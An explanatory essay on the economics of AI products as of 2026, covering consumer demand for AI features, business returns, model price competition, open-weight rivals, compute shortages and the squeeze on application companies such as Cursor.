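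None of this seems to have hurt sales much. In the last three months of 2025, with the new Siri still unreleased, Apple's iPhone revenue rose 23% from a year earlier to a record of about $85 billion. This is good evidence that people bought iPhones for other reasons, but much weaker evidence about whether they would pay for a good AI assistant, since Apple had not yet released one.

In a 2025 survey by the technology site CNET, 11% of American smartphone owners said AI features would make them upgrade, down from 18% a year before. Kevin Terwilliger, Dell's head of product, told PC Gamer in January 2026 that consumers were not buying PCs because of AI, and that it probably confused them more than it helped.

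Microsoft and its hardware partners have spent two years promoting PCs that can run AI models themselves, but the end of support for Windows 10 appears to have led to more PC sales than AI has. In the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft's revenue from selling Windows to PC makers fell 27% from the year before. The company attributed this partly to the previous year's rush to replace computers before support ended, and partly to manufacturers and distributors running down their stocks.

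### The word on the label

Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024, *Journal of Hospitality Marketing & Management*) ran experiments with more than 1,000 American adults to test whether the term "artificial intelligence" puts buyers off. In one, two groups read the same description of a smart television, except that one version mentioned artificial intelligence. The group that saw the term said they were less likely to buy the television. The result was similar across eight kinds of products and services, and stronger for those people considered risky, such as medical devices and financial services. The researchers attribute this to lower "emotional trust", meaning that people felt less comfortable relying on the product.

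The design isolates the effect of the word well, but it leaves out nearly everything else that affects a purchase. Participants spent no money, and the label didn't indicate what the AI would do for them. A larger consumer survey by the research firm Parks Associates suggests a smaller effect. About 24% said an AI label would make them less likely to buy a product, 18% said more likely, and 58% said it would make no difference.

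These results are compatible with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users, since someone can find a chatbot useful and still doubt that a television needs AI. The experiments suggest that marketers should describe what a feature does and leave AI out of the headline. They don't show that buyers don't want the feature itself, and opinions may have changed since 2024.

### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

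The most quoted figure about business use comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at MIT's NANDA project, which develops ways for AI agents to work together. They reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Newspapers turned this into a claim that 95% of pilots had failed. The paper gave this reading some support by referring to the 5% of pilots that succeeded.

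The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. The 5% figure comes from the right-hand column of this table.

| Share of organisations that | General chatbots | Tools for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Succeeded | 40% | 5% |

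The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot of a task-specific tool. Of the 20% that did, a quarter succeeded. Four out of five pilots of general chatbots such as ChatGPT succeeded. A fair headline would have been "75% of pilots of specialised tools failed", which would not have been very surprising for new business software.

The standard for success was also strict and vague. A task-specific tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved everyone a little time might not count, and two executives could judge the same result differently. The sample was small, and people who fill in questionnaires at conferences are not typical of business in general. Challapally and colleagues also recommend systems that remember and learn from feedback, and their own project works on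 something similar.

A more useful finding than the headline was that only about 40% of the companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, but employees at more than 90% of them regularly used personal AI tools for work. Here too, people were using AI without their employers paying for it, and any benefit would have been hard to find in the accounts. Tools bought from outside suppliers also succeeded about twice as often as tools that companies built themselves.

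Larger surveys in 2026 gave less dramatic results, but they were still discouraging. PwC's *29th Global CEO Survey* asked 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries about the previous year. Thirty per cent said AI had increased revenue, 26% said it had lowered costs, and 12% reported both, which leaves 56% who reported neither. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, using samples designed to represent firms in general. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

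The two surveys are more compatible than they seem. A firm might save some money with AI without its chief executive noticing a change in overall productivity, and a three-year average could hide gains from useful AI agents, which appeared only at the end of that period. Both surveys also covered every kind of AI use, so we can't use them to judge whether a feature such as a button in a spreadsheet did better or worse than a new system.

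Return is an unreliable measure of AI's success. Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that revenue per employee, a popular sign of that success, partly reflects a company's power to charge high prices. Firms may also truthfully report no return when AI has saved them money, if competition led them to pass the savings on to customers.

### Coding, search and advertising

GitHub Copilot is the clearest success among features that customers pay for by name. It began as an add-on to programmers' existing code editors and suggested the next few lines as they typed. In three field experiments, Cui and colleagues followed 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, some of whom were randomly given access. Those with access completed about 26% more tasks, with a wide margin of error. SQ Magazine reports 4.7 million paid subscribers at the end of 2025, about 75% more than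 a year earlier. By July 2026, Microsoft counted 50 million users, including those who didn't pay.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Microsoft had been losing an average of more than $20 a month on each user of GitHub Copilot, which cost $10 a month. In the quarter to June 2026 Microsoft began charging by use, and reported significant revenue from the new charges. Use of credits for GitHub's agent features has more than doubled since then. In October, stronger demand for GitHub Copilot helped the business part of Microsoft 365 beat the company's expectations. Programmers were evidently willing to pay for a feature once it did enough work, though many now pay independent companies such as Cursor instead.

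In advertising, AI features earn money without anyone deciding to buy them. Meta said in July 2025 that a new AI model for choosing advertisements had increased conversions, such as purchases and sign-ups, by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. Meta's advertising revenue was about $160 billion in 2024. If advertisers' spending rose in proportion, the improvement would be worth $5–8 billion a year, about as much as the revenue from all Microsoft 365 Copilot seats, which Microsoft has to persuade employers to buy.

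Google placed AI summaries above its ordinary search results, and by mid-2025 more than two billion people a month were seeing them. Google's search revenue grew 17% in the last quarter of 2025, although many observers had expected AI answers to damage the business by giving people less reason to click. That figure doesn't isolate the summaries' contribution.

Competitors that copy these features may still not get the profit. A rival could build an equally good model for choosing advertisements, but it would need Instagram's users to show them to. Office assistants are less protected from competition. When Google reduced the extra charge for Gemini from $20 to $2, buyers of Microsoft's $30 assistant could cite the lower price in negotiations. Microsoft's discounts may have other causes, but discounts are to be expected when a competitor offers a similar feature for almost nothing.

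### Weak models or the wrong form

In office software, the best-supported explanation is that people used AI features but would not pay much extra for them. On phones and PCs, it is hard to tell whether people ignored the features or just didn't buy a device for them. GitHub Copilot in its early days is the best-documented case of a feature that lost money even though people paid for it. Features that were profitable until rivals copied them are harder to identify, because companies rarely publish profits for a single feature.

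Critics often argue that these products disappointed because companies added AI to something old. Friedman, a designer, makes a milder version of this case in his essay *No, People Don’t Want More AI In Their Life*. He thinks, though he offers little data, that many AI features see little use because they interrupt people's normal way of working and because someone has to read, check and correct the output. He recommends better features rather than new products designed around AI. These "AI-second" tools, as he calls them, would fit into existing work and quietly take over the dull parts.

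The time spent checking also explains why the quality of the model matters so much. Suppose a report takes ten minutes to write, and an AI draft takes four minutes to check. If the draft is bad, the user throws it away and spends the full ten minutes writing. When half the drafts are bad, the average time is 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 minutes, so the assistant saves one minute per report, and hardly anyone will bother with it. When one in ten is bad, the average is 5 minutes, so the better model saves five times as much time with the same button, price and place on the screen.

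GitHub Copilot fits this explanation. It was as much an add-on as any button in Word, yet customers paid for it in 2022, when models were much weaker. A programmer can read a suggested line in a second or two, ignore it if it's no use, and run the program to see whether it works. A wrong figure in a summary of a long contract is much harder to spot. So being a feature was not enough to make a product fail, and an early model was good enough where mistakes were easy to catch and discard.

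Microsoft 365 Copilot's recent growth also suggests that quality held it back. Paid seats doubled between January and July 2026, and Microsoft says that users' satisfaction scores doubled over three quarters and that each user now has nearly twice as many conversations with it as a year earlier. But these are Microsoft's own measures, and the company was also discounting heavily. In June it released Cowork, which carries out multi-step tasks and does more than a panel beside a document. Better models made Cowork possible, so the model and the form of the product improved together, and it is impossible to tell from sales figures how much each contributed.

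By October Microsoft had combined chat, Cowork, long-running agents and coding in one program. Satya Nadella told investors that it "comes with all of Office built in" and that the company thinks of Copilot as "the new OS for work". Microsoft now presents Word as part of Copilot, which was a feature of Word three years earlier. If the new version sells well, both those who think AI needs products designed around it and those who expected the company with 470 million seats to win can claim it as a success.

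## Whether AI models are interchangeable

A company that adds AI to its product usually rents the model from someone else. If it could switch to another developer's model without its customers noticing, no developer could charge it much, and the profit from AI would go to other layers of the industry or to users. Prices in 2026 suggest that models are already interchangeable for much everyday work. They are much less interchangeable for the hardest work, for which many customers still pay several times the price of a cheaper model.

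### Bertrand competition

Economists call price competition between sellers of identical products Bertrand competition. The three sellers who undercut one another until their price barely covered their costs were an example. Suppose two developers sell equally good models for a job that costs either of them $2 in computing, and 1,000 customers would each pay up to $10 for it. If both developers charge $6, each gets 500 customers and makes $2,000. If one cuts its price to $5.90, it gets all 1,000 customers and makes $3,900. Both have this reason to undercut the other, so the price falls to about $2.

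A developer with no rival would charge $10 and make a profit of $8,000. The result is known as a paradox because a single extra seller eliminates that profit, when one might expect it to take dozens. But it depends on three assumptions: the models are identical, customers can switch freely, and either developer can serve everyone. The table shows what happens when these assumptions are dropped one at a time.

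| Change to the example | First developer's price | First developer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 | $0 |
| Its model does the job better, making the job worth $13 | $5 | $3,000 |
| Changing developer costs a customer $1.50 | $3.50 | $750 |
| Each developer can serve only 400 customers | $10 | $3,200 |

With the better model, the developer can charge just under $5, because a customer gains $8 either by paying a rival $2 for a job worth $10 or by paying the developer $5 for a job worth $13. With the switching cost, it can charge its existing 500 customers $3.50 before they would gain by switching to a rival that charges $2. With limited capacity, both developers sell out at $10, so neither has a reason to cut its price.

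Switching costs may add less profit than the table suggests, because developers will compete for customers who aren't yet tied to any of them. If each customer buys two jobs, a developer might sell the first for $0.50 so that it can charge $3.50 for the second. It would collect $4 in total, which is what the two jobs cost it. Selling subscriptions below cost, which Narayanan and Kapur mention, could make sense for this reason even if it never leads to large profits.

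### Why inference looks like the pure case

Narayanan and Kapur argue that selling inference meets Bertrand's conditions unusually well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their models near the top of hundreds of public benchmarks, so customers can see that the models perform alike. Apple avoids this problem by selling phones on design and reputation rather than megapixels, which a rival could match. New methods spread quickly between AI developers, so they all spend similar amounts to reach a given quality. Developers can also serve customers almost anywhere, so they lack the local monopoly that a railway may have in its valley.

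Prices are also easy to change. Developers of the best models would struggle to agree to keep prices high, because customers would move to slightly weaker models. Routing software also lets customers send requests to different developers with little or no rewriting of their own programs.

Some of these conditions hold better than others. Switching is easy for a program that sends a model text and gets text back. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that it is harder for a company that has set up an agent. Such a company has given the agent permissions, connected it to other software and written tests around one model's behavior. A bank or hospital may also need a supplier it can hold liable when something goes wrong, and published model parameters do not come with one. The claim that models are alike depends on benchmarks measuring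 what customers need. In 2026, no developer could serve the whole market.

### What has happened to prices

The price of a given level of ability has fallen steeply, while the price of the best models has changed much less. In January 2025, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. DeepSeek R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at maths and science and cost $2.19. Eighteen months later, Claude Fable 5, one of the two highest-ranked models in Taboga's comparison, cost $50. Customers who wanted the best model were still paying nearly as much per token, although the model did far more with each one.

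*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) estimates price trends from 21 model releases. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the average of input and output prices for leading models fell from $45 to $21 per million tokens. The fitted trend was a decline of 24.5% a year, but the sample was too small to rule out no decline. Adjusted for the models' ability, the decline was 38.5% a year.

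That second figure probably understates how fast the price of a fixed level of ability fell. The adjustment divides the price by a capability score, so a model that scores 150 counts as only 15% more product than one that scores 130, even if it can do jobs the weaker model cannot do at any price. Bontadini and colleagues also left DeepSeek R1 out of the trend as a one-off shock, although it's the clearest example of the price-cutting that Bertrand's theory predicts.

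Falling prices don't prove that competition is squeezing developers, because costs have fallen too. In November 2025, Anthropic cut the output price of its Opus models from $75 to $25 per million tokens. Nishball and colleagues think its margin on them rose anyway. If a million tokens had cost $45 to produce before the cut and $7.50 after, for example, the gross margin would have risen from 40% to 70%. Customers also moved from the cheaper Sonnet models to Opus, which raised Anthropic's average revenue per token.

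Customers care about the price of a finished job, and a cheap token can be an expensive way to get one. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a note for the investment research firm PitchBook, assumes that each failed attempt at a task wastes $17 of somebody's time. If an attempt costs *c* dollars in tokens and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a finished task is

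(c + 17 × (1 − p)) / p.

The table applies this formula to one task on three models at July 2026 prices.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Assumed success rate | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.60 | 90% | $2.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.26 | 88% | $2.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | $0.13 | 75% | $5.83 |

Meta's model, Muse Spark, costs about a fifth as much per attempt but more than twice as much per finished task. However, Rolfes assumed these success rates rather than measuring them. If Muse Spark succeeded 88% of the time, it would be the cheapest of the three. If mistakes cost nothing, as in a first draft that someone will rewrite anyway, it would be the cheapest by a wide margin even at 75%.

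The comparison with Gemini is more worrying for Anthropic. Opus finishes the task for six cents less, and only because it is assumed to be two percentage points more reliable. If Gemini also succeeded 90% of the time, it would finish the task for about $2.18. Better quality may therefore protect the leading models from cheap competitors but do little to protect them from one another.

A seller with another source of income could push prices even lower than Bertrand's theory suggests. Rolfes thinks Meta sells Muse Spark near or below cost because it earns its money from advertising. Rolfes estimates that a leading model costs $6–8 per million output tokens to run, while Meta charges $4.25. That estimate uses the same running cost for every model, regardless of size, so it can't show that Meta is losing money. But a company like Meta could afford to sell a model at a loss, as Microsoft could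 afford to give away Internet Explorer.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that open-weight models limit how much the leading developers can charge. They compare the price of the open-weight MiniMax M2.5, which they call the most used Chinese model, with that of Claude Opus 4.6. MiniMax cost $1.15 per million output tokens and Opus cost $25, about 22 times as much.

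A cheaper model limits what Opus can sell for, but the two models' prices show how high that limit can be. If customers thought the models were interchangeable, hardly anyone would buy Opus. The most a customer will pay for Opus is roughly the price of the cheaper model plus whatever the difference in quality is worth to them. That difference may be worth a few cents for sorting email and hundreds of dollars for a week of programming.

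The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind American models, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own tests suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI chose its tests in advance, and two of them were not public, so developers could not easily have trained their models on those questions.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
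|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Fixing known software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Computer security challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

A customer could treat the two models as the same product for maths problems, but not for converting old software. CAISI also combined the results into one scale, on which each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as good. If DeepSeek solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time.

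DeepSeek did, however, have a close competitor at its own level in OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, an American model that is not open-weight and that scored 749. CAISI compared the cost of running the two models on seven tests. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of them, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. OpenAI was thus selling a near-substitute for DeepSeek at a similar price, while charging far more for GPT-5.5.

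The gap has not been constant. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third on one widely used index, level with Opus 4.8. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, much more than earlier Chinese models cost. Kimi K3 also produces a lot of text, and running the whole index with it cost $2,437, compared with $3,753 for Opus 4.8 and $640 for xAI's slightly weaker Grok 4.5. By Taboga's account, Moonshot priced Kimi K3 like a leading model because it was nearly one. This suggests that some models are cheap mainly because they are not good enough to sell for more.

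Investors seem to have considered the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax more replaceable than OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the two days around Kimi K3's release, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%, while futures tied to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5% and 2%. Other news, including the war with Iran, also moved markets on those days, and trading in the futures may have been thin. But the pattern makes sense if a new model competes most directly with models of similar quality whose developers have little else to sell.

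### How often customers switch

Much of the evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where a program can reach many developers' models through one connection. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that applications there commonly use several models at once. New models gain users quickly, and their usage levels off within weeks. Some take customers from competing models, while others mostly bring in new customers.

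Customers may use several models because each is better at something, or because they see them as interchangeable and pick whichever is cheapest that day. Fradkin prefers the first explanation, since if models were interchangeable, every good new release should take customers from its rivals. He concludes that developers have some power over their prices.

More recent figures from Taboga show how quickly new use can go elsewhere.

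| Week beginning | All tokens on OpenRouter | Closed models from four US developers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI lost most of their share in six months, even though their volume nearly tripled. These totals are consistent with most of the market's growth coming from new work that cheap models could do. Some customers did leave, however. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

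Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. According to a study that Taboga cites, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens in mid-2025, and open ones cost $0.23. If those prices still held in July 2026, and the four developers' 23% of tokens sold at the closed-model price and the rest at the open-model price, the four would have collected about 70% of the spending. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) similarly found that revenue on OpenRouter is concentrated in closed models, even though open ones handle the most tokens.

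Activant Capital, an investment firm, also tested whether customers choose the best value and found that they didn't. A model's rank in ability helped predict how much people used it, but its value for money did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the fifth most used model in the data, although some alternatives were both cheaper and better. So part of what developers earn may come from habit and familiar names, and they could lose it if buyers choose more carefully. Uber used up its annual budget for AI coding by April and then limited each engineer to $1,500 a month per tool.

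OpenRouter is not typical of the market. Its users are disproportionately start-ups, and it is designed to make switching easy. It also doesn't host models that customers have adapted to their own work. Fireworks, which does, says it processes 25 trillion tokens a day, about three times Taboga's figure for OpenRouter. Large companies mostly buy through their cloud suppliers, and nobody has published comparable data on how often they switch.

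### The shortage of computing

Nishball and colleagues expect the shortage of computing power to protect developers' margins for the foreseeable future. They note that Anthropic was turning business away by limiting its coding agent to subscriptions of $100 a month or more and blocking some outside tools. The price of a one-year rental of an Nvidia H100 chip had risen 40% since October 2025, even though the chip was by then an old design.

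Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many output tokens per second the world could produce if all of Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The estimate ranged from 20 billion for short requests to 500 million for the very long ones that agents often make. Demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion, so there was plenty of capacity for ordinary chat but possibly too little for agents.

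Demand also appeared to be growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grew 3.4-fold. If the world were using only a tenth of its capacity today, demand would catch up with capacity in a little over two years at those rates. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models and push everyday users towards small ones, which are improving fast enough that these users may not notice the change. It stresses that the demand figures are rough.

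Evans thinks the shortage cannot last. More than $1 trillion of spending on data centres is coming, and he attributes the shortage in early 2026 to the sudden success of a single use, software development. Narayanan and Kapur expect better algorithms to ease the shortage too. But efficiency alone may not end it, because cheaper tokens attract new uses. Evans says that current infrastructure could not support an equally successful consumer product at any price.

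Much of this disagreement is about timing. Both sides could be right, because margins might stay high until the new data centres open and then fall. Present margins therefore don't show what developers will earn once customers can buy as much as they want.

The shortage of computing doesn't fully explain current prices either. If models were identical and only computing were scarce, they would all sell at the same high price. In spring 2026, Kimi K2.6 sold for $4 per million output tokens and GPT-5.5 for $30. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half its price as gross margin and that Moonshot sells Kimi close to cost. If that is right, GPT-5.5 cost about $15 per million output tokens to run, and customers paid about $15 more than that even though a much cheaper model was available. They must have been paying for quality, for convenience or out of habit.

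Scarcity also makes open-weight models less of a threat, because whoever runs them needs chips too. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it couldn't serve them all.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Evans argues that models will become commodities unless something changes. The most important change would be a developer's own AI helping it improve faster than its rivals can. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks looking for this at Anthropic, with access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks.

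*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up and saw no obvious bottleneck to further speed-up over the next year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of that acceleration to AI. He argues that Anthropic would have increased its research computing as well, because researchers who produce more ideas need more computing to test them. The cause matters to competitors because a rival with enough money can buy computing, at least once the shortage eases, but cannot buy a model that Anthropic has not released.

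Faster research gives a developer a lasting lead only if its rivals don't speed up too. Leading models have recently gained about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, and Kimi K2.6 was 8 points behind GPT-5.5. Suppose three leading developers are level, with an open-weight model 8 points behind them. If one of the three doubles its pace to 30 points a year and nobody else does, after a year it will be 15 points ahead of the other two and 23 ahead of the open-weight model. It could then charge a high price for work that only its model can do. If all three double their pace and the open-weight developer doesn't, the open-weight model will still be 23 points behind, but the three leaders will be level and have as much reason as before to undercut one another.

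Narayanan and Kapur dismissed the prospect of a runaway leader in July 2026, before METR's findings made it more plausible. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If that happened, the price of a token would matter little.

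Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it knows something valuable that its rivals do not. This counts against the idea that new methods spread almost at once.

Rivals may still catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusations are disputed. Taboga argues that copied answers might not be enough, because a model that only imitates has not learned to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will go wrong in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks. A copy could therefore do well on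 short tests but poorly as an agent on long tasks.

### Customer data and limits on open-weight models

Customer data could also make models differ. Every developer collects conversations, corrections and signs of satisfaction that its rivals can't buy. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that this data will help AI developers as much as it helped Google, which by 2008 had far more searches to learn from than Microsoft. They think the leading AI developers have a much smaller advantage over open-weight models. Each developer might instead become best at something different because its data is different. Google has YouTube and an index of the web, while Anthropic sees a lot of business use. Evans counts such specialization as another way to gain lasting power over prices, and it would not require any single developer to win.

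Governments could also remove the cheapest competitors by restricting open models. Evans reports that China was considering rules for them and that people close to President Trump had raised the idea. China's decision would matter more, because the United States has had no leading open-weight model since Meta gave up on Llama. Nobody could recall the copies already in circulation, but they would fall further behind newer models every month.

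Customers would still have cheap closed models, such as GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.5, but they would depend on a few companies continuing to compete. To guard against that, Garicano and Saa-Requejo want Europe and other middle powers to pay for a shared open-weight model, one or two steps behind the best. It would be useful even if few customers used it, as long as buyers could credibly threaten to switch to it.

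## Whether application companies can keep what they earn

Cheap models help application companies only if those companies can keep what they save. People who see AI as a platform assume that they can, because rivals will find it hard to copy a product designed around AI. In *Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity?*, Bersin supports this view with the history of databases. In the late 1990s Oracle, Sybase, Informix and others competed on clever features, until customers stopped caring which database they had and focused on the programs that used it. Bersin, whose own company sells an AI application for human resources departments, expects the same to happen with models.

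His comparison leaves out what happened to Oracle. Oracle stayed very profitable because moving a company's records to another database was so much trouble, and in 2005 it bought PeopleSoft, one of the largest application companies.

TechRadar's *Bad news*, a column by Jeff McMillan of the firm McMillanAI, compares AI to cloud computing instead. Start-ups once sold tools for managing and monitoring rented computers, and the big cloud companies absorbed those tools as features. Thousands of other companies sold finished software over the internet and prospered without owning a server. But those companies spent a fairly small part of their revenue on computing, and Amazon didn't compete with most of the software it hosted. Many AI application companies spend a much larger share of their revenue on computing and face much more competition from their suppliers.

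### Between the supplier and the customer

An application company often buys its most expensive input from a competitor. The venture capital firm Bessemer found that 20 fast-growing AI companies had an average gross margin of about 25%, according to *有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* ("AI applications have users and revenue but are not a good business"), an article by 祝 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet LatePost. Mature cloud software usually has a gross margin of about 70%. If direct costs rise by 10%, the average company in Bessemer's group loses $7.50 of the $25 gross profit it makes on each $100 of sales, or 30%, while the mature software company loses $3 of its $70, or about 4%.

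The supplier can also serve the same customer for less than an application company can. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* reports that a customer on Anthropic's $200 plan may use up to $5,000 of compute a month. If that figure is at list prices and Anthropic's gross margin is about 70%, as SemiAnalysis estimates, such a customer costs Anthropic about $1,500. An application company that bought the same tokens at list price would pay $5,000. Both would lose money at $200 a month, but the application company would lose nearly four times as much.

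A model developer can see from the requests it handles which kinds of application are catching on, and it knows before anyone else what its next model can do. A better general model can also destroy an application without the developer deliberately copying it. One Chinese company charged about 70 yuan for an academic paper that cost 0.1 or 0.2 yuan to generate. In 2023 it took in about 10 million yuan and kept around half as profit. By 2025 customers could get long documents cheaply or for free from the chatbots Kimi and DeepSeek, and the company's daily sales fell from tens of thousands of yuan to a few hundred, and then to zero.

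An application company may also lose control of where customers start their work. In 2026 Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all launched AI agents for office tasks. Traffic to 17 such agents tripled between March and June, and these three companies' products received two-thirds of the increase. Tencent gives each free user credits worth about 25 yuan a month. One founder who had planned a similar product told 祝 that he would build a plug-in for the large companies' agents instead. He compared the agents to browsers and his plug-in to a web page, which needs a browser to open it.

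OpenAI and Anthropic take 89% of the revenue of 35 leading AI start-ups, according to an analysis by the news site The Information cited in *Where Are the Killer AI-Native Application Companies?* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Some of that revenue presumably comes from the other 33 start-ups, because they have to buy models.

### A $20 subscription

Suppose an application company has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. Nine hundred are light users and cost the company $5 each in model fees. The other 100 leave agents running for hours and cost $200 each. The company takes in $20,000 and pays its supplier $24,500, so its gross margin is about −23%.

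The company also has 850 people on free trials, who cost it $2 each. Its gross margin falls from −23% to −31% if it counts that spending as a direct cost of sales, but doesn't change if it counts it as a marketing expense. The company loses the same amount of money either way.

The table leaves out the free trials and compares what might happen next.

| Change | Monthly revenue | Model fees | Gross profit |
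|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $24,500 | −$4,500 |
| A rival takes half the light users | $11,000 | $22,250 | −$11,250 |
| The company switches to a model that costs half as much | $20,000 | $12,250 | $7,750 |
| It limits everyone to $20 of model use | $20,000 | $6,500 | $13,500 |
| It charges for use above $20, at cost plus 10% | $39,800 | $24,500 | $15,300 |

Light users subsidize heavy ones, so a rival could target light users with a $12 plan and still earn $7 on each.

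A usage limit works well at first. Heavy users pay $20 and cost $20 to serve, so the company breaks even on them and profits from light users. But if better agents turn light users into heavy ones and everyone reaches the limit, the profit disappears.

Charging for extra use looks best in the table because its figures assume nobody leaves. Each heavy user's bill would rise from $20 to $218, while the model supplier might offer its own $200 plan that covers more use. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noticed that Cursor and Anthropic both sold a $200 plan with 20 times the use of their $20 plan. He expected most engineers to struggle to justify two $200 subscriptions, so whichever company sold the first would have a good chance of keeping the customer.

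### How Cursor grew and lost money

Cursor is a code editor with AI built in. Four MIT classmates founded its maker, Anysphere, in 2022 and launched the product in 2023. Its annualised sales rose from $100 million to $1 billion during 2025, according to Au Yeung (2025) of the Wall Street Journal. They reached $2.7 billion in the spring of 2026, and Sacra estimates that they were $4 billion in May.

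Cursor was spending more on computing than it charged. The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin* reports a gross margin of −23% for the quarter to January 2026, meaning each dollar of sales cost $1.23 to supply. Including free users, the margin was about −31%. Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups, had earlier traced the worst losses to individual programmers whose heavy use of their subscriptions left Cursor with large bills from Anthropic. Large companies were better customers because they paid partly by use.

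Anthropic depended on Cursor too. 鲍, in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a history of the company, reports an employee's estimate that Cursor had once supplied 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue. Before Anthropic released its own coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, its executives reportedly assured Cursor's managers that the product was more of a research project than a major business. A year after the release, Claude Code's annualised revenue was $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's.

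Anthropic undercut Cursor, its customer, and its Opus 4.5 model also challenged Cursor's design. Cursor's founders had built an editor in which a person and an AI wrote code together. Over the 2025 winter holidays, Cursor employees tried Opus 4.5 and found that programmers no longer needed to check every line. A programmer could describe a feature and leave an agent to build it. Staff returned on 5 January 2026 to a meeting titled "War Time", according to Forbes' *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026). Cursor had been designed around AI from the start, but the best form for such a product changed within three years.

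Cursor's best defence was to buy less from Anthropic. It had introduced its own model, Composer, in November 2025, and it began sending some work to cheaper models such as Kimi. By April this had brought a slight gross profit, according to TechCrunch's sources, though Cursor was still losing money on individual customers while making a gross profit on large companies. Composer was built from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi, but Cursor says that more than 85% of the work on the May version was its own. Without open-weight models, Cursor would have needed far more money and time to reduce its reliance on Anthropic.

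### How SpaceX bought Cursor

Cursor also needed computing power. In April 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX, which by then owned the model developer xAI, agreed either to buy Cursor later that year for $60 billion or to pay it $10 billion for joint work. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) calculated that $60 billion was 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue of $2 billion. Dina's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (2026) reported that SpaceX signed a binding agreement in June to pay the full price in shares.

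The sale closed in August. In its announcement, Cursor (2026) said SpaceX's chips would help it build stronger models that cost less to run. Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*.

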